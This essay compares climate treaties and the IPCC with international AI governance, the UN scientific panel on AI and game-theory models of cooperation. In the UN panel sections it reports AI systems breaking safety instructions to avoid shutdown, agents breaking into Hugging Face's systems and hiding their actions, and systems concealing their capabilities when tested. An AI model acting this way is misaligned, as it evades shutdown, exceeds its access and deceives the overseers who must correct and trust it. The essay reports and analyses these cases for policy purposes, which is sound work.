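Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states may keep their treaties because the treaties require little. A government that breaks an agreement avoids the burden of complying but risks a later penalty, so it has reason to comply only if the expected penalty is larger than the burden. Deeper agreements require more burdensome changes, so governments gain more by cheating and the penalty must be larger to deter them. If nearly all members comply with a treaty that has no penalties, it probably required little that they were not already willing to do.

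Rogelj reports that many countries need stronger policies to meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges under the Paris Agreement. Those on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce anyway, so their compliance is weak evidence that the agreement changed their behavior.

Downs and colleagues take a government's interests largely as given, but a treaty can sometimes change them. If foreign pressure helped create China's clean-energy industry, as Tu thinks, an undemanding target may have built a constituency for a harder one.

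The main defence of shallow agreements is that governments can deepen them later. The ozone treaties began with a convention that required no cuts, and the Montreal Protocol then added them. The Paris Agreement asks governments to strengthen their targets every five years, and China's commitments did get stronger. In 2009 it set a target for emissions intensity, in 2014 it promised that its emissions would peak, and in 2025 it promised an absolute cut. But in a 2000 article, Downs, Kyle Danish and Barsoom questioned whether treaties that start out weak and inclusive become deeper than others.

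So far, countries have strengthened their Paris targets too slowly. UNEP calculates that the newest pledges would cut global emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. Keeping warming below 2°C would require a cut of about 24%, and the lowest emissions path still available for returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require 45%. Rogelj points out that the gap to 1.5°C looks smaller than in earlier reports only because UNEP now measures it against a less ambitious path, after governments missed the old one.

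### The American exits

In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave the 1992 framework convention, making it the first country to announce that it would do so. The United Nations dates the formal notice to 27 February 2026. Under the convention's terms, a country that leaves it also leaves its protocols, so the United States could not belong to the Paris Agreement while outside the convention, even if a later government wished it to.

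It is unclear whether the president had the authority to do this alone. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal explains that the Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to none in 1992, while Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote. The American constitution gives the Senate a role in joining treaties but does not mention leaving them. When members of Congress challenged President Carter's withdrawal from a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979, the Supreme Court declined to rule on the matter. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the mainstream legal view is that a president can withdraw alone.

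Lawyers also disagree about how the United States could rejoin. Some argue that the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention still stands, so a future president could rejoin it in 90 days and then Paris in another 30. No court has tested this. Joanna Depledge, a researcher on climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks that the Senate would have to vote again and that the United States now has no way to return. Because Obama joined Paris without a Senate vote, it was easy to leave but also easy to rejoin. Senate approval of the convention did not stop Trump from leaving it and may make it harder for a successor to rejoin.

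The IPCC is a body of governments rather than a treaty and has no procedure for withdrawal. A government can only stop taking part, as the United States had already done. In March 2025 the United States missed a plenary session for the first time since the panel's founding in 1988, and it missed another that October. It also stopped funding the convention and failed to report its emissions in 2025, while it still belonged to both climate treaties. The United States therefore stopped cooperating well before its formal exits.

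The effect on American emissions is less clear, because neither their rise in 2025 nor the fall expected in 2026 is strong evidence about the treaty. Emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than in any other country. UNEP attributes the rise to electricity demand and a revival of coal power. Harlan adds that new AI data centres drove much of that demand, while a cold winter added to fuel use. The Global Carbon Project expects American carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 1.3% in 2026, mainly because coal use is dropping back.

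Canada is an earlier example of a country leaving when its commitment became expensive, which supports Downs and colleagues' argument. It ratified Kyoto but missed its target by a wide margin. In December 2011 its government gave notice of withdrawal rather than buy credits to cover the difference, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could hold Canada to account.

### Pressure from outside the talks

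China has never left a climate treaty, but it has used climate talks to put pressure on the United States over Taiwan. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Three days after she landed, China's foreign ministry suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs and crime with the United States, and cancelled several military dialogues. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to resume the climate talks when they met in Bali that November.

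The suspension lasted only about three months and did little visible damage to either country's climate policy. China kept its targets and its solar factories continued production, since neither depended on meetings with American officials. An AI agreement might depend far more on contact between the governments, particularly if inspectors had to visit data centres or governments had to warn each other about a dangerous system. A three-month interruption could then leave each side unsure what the other was building.

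The United States has also tried to stop other countries from acting. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, approved a plan to make ships use cleaner fuel or pay for their emissions. According to Carbon Brief, the Trump administration threatened to impose tariffs on countries that supported the plan and to take away their negotiators' visas. When the members met in October to adopt the plan, they voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

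The United States went beyond free riding. It not only refused to pay the charge but also worked to stop other countries from paying, because the charge would have applied to ships serving American trade too. A country that left an AI agreement could similarly try to keep others out by offering chips or models only to governments that refused to join.

### Antalya

COP31 ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, and was the longest UN climate conference ever held. Turkey and Australia, which presided together, proposed an overall political statement called the Antalya Pact, but it failed in the final hours. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact because it had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels.

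In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) of Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries, blame the EU. In their account, the EU, which claimed the support of 130 countries, threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. Groups that together included more than 100 developing countries opposed the demand. Many developing countries would have accepted the weaker text, although they disliked what it offered on finance. Environmental groups were more sympathetic to the EU's refusal. Patricia Zurita of Conservation International told Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, that a weak agreement would have been worse than none.

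Governments did adopt narrower decisions on adaptation to climate change, technology, a work programme on climate finance, and a three-year extension of talks on helping workers who depend on fossil fuels. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries endorsed a voluntary goal of raising electricity's share of final energy use from just over 20% to 35% by 2035.

The items that failed matter more for the argument about depth. Governments could not agree on the work programme for stronger emission cuts or on guidance about what national targets should contain, both ways to make the Paris pledges more demanding. They also could not agree to change how the conference makes decisions. It works by consensus, so a fairly small group can block a text for being too demanding or, as in Antalya, too weak.

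The absence of the United States may have contributed. Biniaz had predicted early in the year that agreement could become harder without the country, which had often brokered compromises. But the same dispute over fossil fuels had divided governments at COP30 a year earlier, and American negotiators might well have opposed any mention of fossil fuels.

### The cost of a late exit

Climate diplomacy can withstand a good deal of this kind of reversal. According to UNEP, five years of global emissions at the current rate raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. The United States produces roughly an eighth of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, so even if leaving the Paris Agreement had doubled American emissions for five years, which it has not, the extra warming would be little more than a hundredth of a degree. UNEP also attributed 0.1°C of warming to the American withdrawal, but that figure assumes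 the country drops its pledges permanently. Some damage from warming, such as the loss of ice sheets, is irreversible, but one country's absence for a presidential term adds only slightly to the risk.

The other members also keep most of what they have built. A solar farm still produces cheap electricity after a government abandons its climate target. Depledge argues that an American exit would have been a serious threat ten years ago but is not one now.

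Leaving an AI limit could be far more damaging than leaving a climate agreement. If the United States and China both agreed not to train systems above a certain size, each would still have its chips, its engineers and whatever they had learned in the meantime, so either government could leave and start a larger training run almost at once. If the resulting system helped to design the next one, or gave its owner a decisive advantage in cyberattacks, the country still observing the limit might fall too far behind to catch up within a few months.

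A notice period would help only if the departing country kept complying until the period ended. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice, which is longer than the seven months by which Finke estimates American AI models lead Chinese ones. But the United States stopped reporting and attending meetings long before its exits took effect. Exit clauses proposed for AI treaties need to cover such early noncompliance as well as formal withdrawal.

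A country that left an AI agreement might not gain a lasting lead. The other government could resume training as soon as it detected the breach, and an agreement that put chips under joint control or dismantled them would slow down the country that left. If the danger is loss of control, the country that rushes ahead is also exposed to it, although that won't deter a government that doubts the danger. But before signing, each government has to consider how badly it could lose if the other left first. The American record on climate gives Beijing a specific reason to worry, because one president's promise may last only until the next takes office. With AI, China might not be able to wait four years for another president.

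## Scientific panels and agreement on the danger

A government that doubts AI is dangerous has little reason to accept limits on it, whatever its rival does. Governments asked the IPCC to establish what scientists knew about climate change, and some people in the AI industry want an equivalent for AI. Suleyman, who co-founded the leading AI laboratory DeepMind, argues in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* that politicians need to understand what they are regulating before they can regulate it well. He proposes an independent body of experts to inform them.

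### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC carries out no research of its own. Its authors assess what others have published, and a full round of reports takes six to seven years. The main reports go through the same steps:

1. Experts draft an outline, and the member governments amend and approve it. Governments therefore commission the report and decide which questions it covers.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau that the governments elect chooses the authors. The IPCC does not pay them. More than 700 served in the round that ended in 2023.
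3. The authors read the published literature and write chapters, grading their main findings by how sure they are. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.
4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment. The 2021 volume on physical science drew more than 78,000.
5. Government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until nobody objects to any sentence. The authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing.

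Approval makes a finding harder for a government to deny, because its own delegates agreed to the wording. In Madrid in November 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought hard over whether the summary should attribute climate change to people at all. The delegates eventually agreed that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, calls these words historic. After Madrid, an oil exporter could not easily dismiss the finding as the opinion of a few scientists.

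A government can still approve a report and then refuse to endorse it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but the US State Department announced that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let that year's climate conference "welcome" the report.

Approval is also slow. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the politicisation of climate change has made approval increasingly difficult. At several meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments could not agree on when the next reports should appear.

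Government approval can also weaken a summary's content. The draft IPCC summary that governments reviewed in Berlin in April 2014 had charts that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions had grown fastest. Several middle-income countries feared that others would use the charts against them in the talks leading to Paris, and governments removed them. The charts stayed in the underlying report, which far fewer people read.

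*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on estimating AI risks, argues more broadly that the need for consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that its reports have understated how fast the climate was changing. This criticism is fairer for some findings than for others. In 2007 the IPCC left a possible acceleration of ice flow out of its range for sea-level rise, but it did so because it could not yet estimate the effect. Its temperature projections have held up well.

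### Whether the reports moved reluctant governments

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes all six main IPCC reports as closely tied to high-level climate policy, and proposes that a leading AI conference take on a similar role. Treaty talks followed the first report in 1990, Kyoto followed the second, and the Paris Agreement came a year after the fifth was complete. But governments time the reports to feed into negotiations, so the dates would match even if the reports had changed nobody's mind.

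The clearest sign of influence on a reluctant government came in July 1996, when the American delegation at a conference in Geneva endorsed the findings of the 1995 report and announced for the first time that the United States would support binding emission targets. A year later, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which set two conditions that no report on atmospheric physics could have met.

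When President Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, he cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" among his reasons in a letter to senators. The White House then asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the IPCC's conclusions. The academy broadly agreed with them in June, but Bush still did not return to the protocol, so doubt about the science was evidently not the main reason for leaving.

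China took part in the IPCC throughout the years when it refused any limit on its emissions. Its argument was about who should pay, so it did not need to dispute the science. The "carbon space" argument in Copenhagen even depended on the science, since it assumed the atmosphere could safely take only so much more carbon dioxide.

The reports had more effect on governments that were already willing to act. The 2018 report found that carbon dioxide emissions had to reach net zero around 2050 to hold warming to 1.5°C. Britain asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target in light of the report, and in 2019 it wrote net zero by 2050 into law.

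An AI panel would probably have a similar effect. It could help persuade a government that holds back because it doubts the danger, but would do less to persuade one that accepts the danger and fears its rival more. In either case, the panel would need a plan for getting its findings acted on. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell drew on interviews and roundtables for *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, which advises a new panel on antibiotic resistance to settle this early, along with how to let poorer countries take a meaningful part.

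### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit backed a first shared assessment of advanced AI, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full edition, came out in February 2026. More than 100 independent experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international bodies. The panel advises on the report, but governments do not approve its text.

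The report concentrates on what it calls emerging risks, those that arise from the most capable general-purpose systems. According to the report, researchers now have robust evidence on some of these risks, such as harm from AI-generated media and from weaknesses in cybersecurity, but others remain poorly understood. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, only about two months before it appeared. The IPCC's rounds of review would not allow such a late cutoff.

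### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and serve in a personal capacity.

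Governments argued over how much influence they should have over the panel. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a loose link that let governments guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which a political council could amend the experts' text by a two-thirds majority, add dissenting footnotes, and approve the result by the same majority if consensus failed. This would have given governments some ownership of the findings without letting any one of them veto the text. In the final design, neither governments nor the UN approve what the panel publishes.

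Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, though Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. But leaving them out would have given the panel less of the relevant expertise, much of which is in those firms.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks and released it on 1 July 2026. The panel found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. No reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel warned that the result may be catastrophic if risk management keeps lagging behind capabilities. It also described large benefits, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures,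 which more than three million researchers use.

Other findings are relevant to who would have to agree to any limit. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. 118 countries, most of them poorer, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

The report contains no policy recommendations. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters at a United Nations briefing that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because it contained only what 40 people from very different backgrounds could agree on. Her account suggests that a panel of independent experts will also tend towards caution, which critics of the IPCC often blame on governments.

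The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, about two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three have now come together outside a laboratory.

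The panel's immediate lesson from the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions, and hide what they are doing. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control.

No IPCC report has followed an event so quickly. But Oweke points out that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so a government that dislikes a brief has an easy excuse to ignore it.

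### American opposition and Chinese support

The United States opposed the panel from the start of its work. It forced a recorded vote on the appointments, which the General Assembly approved by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and argued that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes the same delegation as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

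The panel has no power to dictate anything, so this was an objection to the UN's involvement rather than to any scientific finding. It came a month after Trump ordered the United States out of the IPCC. Government approval of the panel's text would therefore have achieved little in Washington, at least for now, because approval can commit a government only if it takes part. However, two Americans sit on the panel, and American officials can read its reports.

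China voted for the panel and asked it to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, a core issue. Chinese state media have been open about the more alarming findings. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls the IPCC a blueprint for assessing AI risks and supports putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-led the report with a Cambridge researcher.

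Beijing gives up little by offering such support. The panel proposes no limits and does not cover military AI, and help with capacity-building appeals to the developing countries whose votes China seeks at the UN. China's years in the IPCC show that a government can support a scientific body and still refuse binding limits.

By November 2026, the argument over the UN's role had spread well beyond the United States. A General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft on AI governance that also dealt with support for the panel. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union, which had welcomed the panel in February, was among the objectors. The EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand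 described their objections as mainly procedural. The dispute was not about the panel's evidence, but a panel whose mandate comes from the General Assembly may find it hard to avoid such disputes.

### What there is to measure

Climate scientists had something definite to measure. An observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii has recorded the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and any country with the right instruments can check the figure. As temperatures rose, the IPCC's conclusions became firmer. In 1990 it expected that observations would not show the greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. In 1995 it described a "discernible" human influence on the climate. In 2001 it judged human activity the likely cause of most of the recent warming, and it revised "likely" to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on warming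 unequivocal.

AI researchers have no equivalent of the Mauna Loa record. They mostly measure capabilities with standard sets of questions called benchmarks, which quickly become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026, which leaves little room to distinguish a very capable system from an even better one. The UN panel adds that systems sometimes memorise published answers, and that they may recognise when they are being tested and could then hide what they can do. Benchmarks also don't measure how much danger follows from a given ability.

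Experts disagree widely about that danger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* notes that they disagree most about extreme risks, which would be the main reason for an international limit. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% on most versions of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more.

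Governments could still agree that the danger deserves precautions without agreeing on its exact size, because even a 5% risk would be intolerable in any other industry. But the spread of opinion lets each government choose the experts who suit it, and a limit that is worth adopting if the risk is 20% may not look worth adopting if it is 1%.

Another difficulty is that companies hold much of the evidence. The UN panel found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2024 that a rigorous assessment should rely on peer-reviewed research, but that doing so excludes the most current information, which companies keep private. An AI panel could therefore follow the IPCC's rules and still miss the most important facts.

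Companies also held climate evidence. Exxon's scientists projected global warming accurately in the late 1970s and 1980s, while the company cast doubt on the science in public. But university and government scientists could reach the same results because they were studying the same atmosphere. Outside researchers can study an unreleased AI system only if the laboratory that built it gives them access.

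Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop suggested a partial remedy from aviation. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report mistakes in confidence, and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The workshop report describes the system as an answer to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. A similar system for AI would give a panel more information to assess, but only if people at the laboratories notice problems and are willing to report them.

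### Acting before the evidence is clear

Perlo's point that climate talks started early is one reply to the problem of expert disagreement, and the dates support it. Scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, warned about climate change in 1980 and 1985, and governments agreed on the framework convention three years before the IPCC found a discernible human influence. Governments that wait for AI experts to agree are therefore asking for more scientific agreement than they required on climate.

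The reply is a better reason to start talks than to expect limits from them. Kyoto's binding targets came only after the 1995 finding. Firmer science does not guarantee a stricter agreement either, since the Paris Agreement followed the strongest report up to that time but was less binding than Kyoto.

The UN panel gives a different reason for not waiting, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to decide well, but AI develops so fast that it may be too late to act once the evidence exists. Climate policy had a milder form of this problem because greenhouse gases build up over decades. Governments that waited for the 1995 report made their task harder but could still act.

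The dilemma can also help a government that would rather not act, because weak evidence is a respectable reason for delay, as it was for Bush in 2001. The September brief is meant to remove that excuse by not treating uncertainty about loss of control as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. An official in Washington or Beijing could fully accept this and still think it more dangerous to let the other country build such systems first.

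## Free riding on emissions and racing in AI

In both climate and AI negotiations, governments would gain from a common limit but have reasons to ignore it. Economists study such situations with games, simple models in which each player's result depends partly on what the others do. The games below use invented numbers to illustrate how an emitter's reasons for holding back from agreement differ from an AI power's.

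### Ten countries and a treaty

Suppose that ten countries can each cut their emissions once. A cut costs the country that makes it 4.5 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. A country therefore loses 3.5 by cutting, regardless of how many others cut, so none of them does. If all ten cut, each would gain 10 at a cost of 4.5 and end up 5.5 better off. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

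A treaty can help because its members decide together and count the benefits to all of them. In a group of four, each cut brings the group 4 and costs 4.5, so no member cuts. In a group of five, each cut brings the group 5, so all five cut. Each member then gains a net 0.5, while each of the five outsiders gains 5 without cutting.

This treaty of five is self-enforcing, meaning that it holds without a higher authority because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If a member left, the other four would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its 0.5. If an outsider joined, it would receive 6, but subtracting 4.5 for its own cuts would leave it with 1.5 instead of 5. A treaty of all ten does not last, because a country that leaves still benefits from the other nine cuts and gains 9 rather than 5.5. Treaties of six to nine members fail for the same reason. The countries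 end up with a total gain of 27.5, half of what full cooperation would bring.

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, gives the general rule in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016). The number of countries that join a treaty is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one country. Large treaties therefore form mainly where there is little to gain. If each cut gave every country only 0.48 instead of 1, it would take ten members to make cutting worthwhile, and all ten would join, but each would be only 0.3 better off. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom similarly concluded that compliance is easiest to obtain when a treaty requires little.

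### A known danger and an unknown one

So far the example includes only the gradual benefits of lower emissions. Full cooperation is stable if there is also a catastrophe that costs each country 20 unless all ten cut. If the other nine cut, the tenth would save 4.5 by refusing, but it would lose its benefit of 1 and suffer the catastrophe, so it cuts too. The same reasoning applies to every country.

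Doing nothing is also stable, because if nobody else cuts, one country's cut cannot prevent the catastrophe and leaves that country 3.5 worse off. Economists call this a coordination game. It has more than one stable outcome, and the players need only enough confidence in one another to reach the one they all prefer. A treaty can provide that confidence by setting out what each government will do.

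*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) finds the same result in a fuller model, where each further cut costs more than the last. If countries know where the catastrophe begins, and it is bad enough compared with the cost of avoiding it, the threat of catastrophe in effect enforces the treaty. A mild catastrophe would not be enough. If each country lost 3 instead of 20, the tenth country in the example would still refuse to cut, because the other nine countries' cuts, minus the loss of 3, would leave it with 6, while cutting would leave it with 5.5.

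Suppose instead that the number of cuts needed to prevent catastrophe is unknown, and equally likely to be any number from one to ten. Each further cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which is worth 2 to every country. Together with the ordinary benefit of 1, this makes a cut worth 3 to the country that makes it, less than the 4.5 it costs. Once again no country cuts on its own, and each loses 20, although ten cuts would certainly have prevented the catastrophe.

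The risk of catastrophe makes cooperation far more valuable, but the self-enforcing treaty is smaller and achieves even less than it did without that risk. Because a cut is worth 3 to each country, two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, and no third country gains by joining. With only two countries cutting, the chance of catastrophe is still 80%.

Barrett finds that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. A loss that is equally likely to be 10 or 30 has the same effect as a loss of 20, at least for governments that base their decisions on the average loss. Cooperation depends instead on how precisely countries know where the danger begins. If the required number of cuts lay between six and ten, the tenth cut would be worth 5 and full cooperation would hold, but if the range were five to ten, the tenth cut would be worth about 4.3 and cooperation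 would fail.

### What happened in the laboratory

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested these predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played for real money in groups of ten, and nobody told them that the game was about the climate. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. The cheap chips stood for ordinary emission cuts and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but every member lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips.

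Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. Ten groups knew both the threshold and the loss. Ten knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, ten knew the loss but only that the threshold would be between 100 and 200 chips, and ten knew only the ranges for both. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had bought.

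Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. In both failures, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of loss, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

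The groups with an unknown threshold proposed higher targets than the other groups, about 166 chips on average compared with about 150, and pledged roughly one chip more per student, but they bought only about half as many chips. In a questionnaire afterwards, students said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. In a later experiment, summarised in Barrett's slides (2016), players could review one another's promises. Targets and pledges rose, but contributions did not.

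Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They used the same game with 500 students and five ranges for the threshold, all centred on 150 chips. Their model predicted that cooperation would hold if the range was narrower than 15.8 chips and fail if it was wider.

| Threshold in chips | Groups (of ten) that avoided the loss for certain | Students who kept their pledges |
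|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 range still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, while no group in the two ranges below it avoided the loss. The figures for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same groups. The new evidence is in the middle three rows. Even so, a fairly small increase in uncertainty was enough to end cooperation.

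Students playing once for a few euros are a poor stand-in for governments that deal with each other for decades, and the players were all equally rich and equally exposed. The model also predicted that players would buy nothing when the threshold was unknown, yet many bought the ten cheap chips. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that cooperation also collapsed in later experiments when players did not know the threshold, but that they still cooperated more than when there was no threshold at all. Fear of a climate catastrophe may therefore have reduced emissions somewhat, but not enough to prevent one.

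Talking also helps when the players' interests allow them to cooperate. Barrett describes an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, in which groups of six students had to reach a known threshold without communicating. Half of the ten groups failed. Barrett attributes the failures to the ban on communication, arguing that a treaty could easily have coordinated the students' contributions.

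The danger from frontier AI resembles the unknown threshold more than the known one. No one knows at what level of capability people would lose control of a system, or whether there is a single such level. Barrett's analysis implies that establishing where the danger begins would help cooperation more than settling how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be, which is largely what public debate about AI concerns.

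In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such signs could make the threshold less uncertain, for example if both governments agreed that a system copying itself to outside computers had crossed it. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that signals of an approaching climate tipping point may come too late, turn out to be false alarms, or leave too wide a range of possible thresholds to change what governments do.

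Barrett instead prefers treaties that change the payoffs directly. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted trade with countries outside it. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking trade to a public good at best creates a coordination game.

### Winners and losers at home

Some political scientists doubt that free riding is the main obstacle to climate policy. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that the main conflict is within countries, between groups that gain from climate policy, such as wind turbine manufacturers, and groups that lose from it, such as coal regions. If free riding were the main problem, they reasoned, governments would match one another's policies and do little without a formal agreement to restrain free riders. Their review of climate policies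 found neither pattern. The European Union's decision to start its carbon market after the United States had abandoned Kyoto fits their view.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action do not make either prediction, so the evidence cannot count against them. The ten-country example supports this reply. In its basic form, each country's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so there is no reason to expect governments to match one another. A large country that gained 5 from its own cut would make that cut without any treaty. But if the model is compatible with governments matching each other or not, and with their acting or not, existing policies cannot do much to confirm it either.

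The two explanations can also be combined. The example treats each country as a single player with a fixed cost of 4.5, but domestic politics largely determines how high that cost looks to a government. A prime minister who needs coal miners' votes will see a higher cost than one who needs turbine makers' votes. If the cost fell below 1, all ten countries would cut emissions without an agreement. Something like this may have happened with solar power.

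On Aklin and Mildenberger's argument, an important question for AI would be who in the United States and China would gain or lose from a limit. The companies and investors who would lose know what is at stake for them and can lobby against the limit. The people who would be safer are far more numerous but have less reason to organise, since each gains only a small reduction in risk. Climate politics also faces this obstacle, but a government that overcomes its domestic opponents on climate can start cutting emissions. An American president who overcame the AI industry's objections would still have to consider what Chinese laboratories might do.

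### AI safety as a public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and co-authors from several countries, including China, examine how far climate economics applies to AI. They treat protection from dangerous AI as a global public good, like a stable climate. Like Grey and Segerie, they warn that companies and governments may leave the cost of this protection to others.

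The parallel is weaker for AI safety methods. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research often improves capabilities too, and that some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work. A government may therefore keep a safety method secret to preserve its technological lead, even though sharing it would make everyone safer. Countries also guard clean-energy technology for commercial reasons, but they rarely fear that another country will turn it into a weapon.

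A leading AI power might still invest in safety even if others do not. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for players who gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. The United States or China could be in this position, since either would suffer badly if its own systems failed. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may provoke each other into racing.

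AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied Barrett's classification of public goods to the development of superintelligent systems. In his classification, protecting the climate depends on the total effort of all countries. Defence against an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one country could deflect it for everyone. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons depends on mutual restraint. According to AI Impacts, the technical problem of making AI safe depends on the single best effort, as asteroid defence does, while stopping governments from seizing AI's benefits for themselves depends on mutual restraint.

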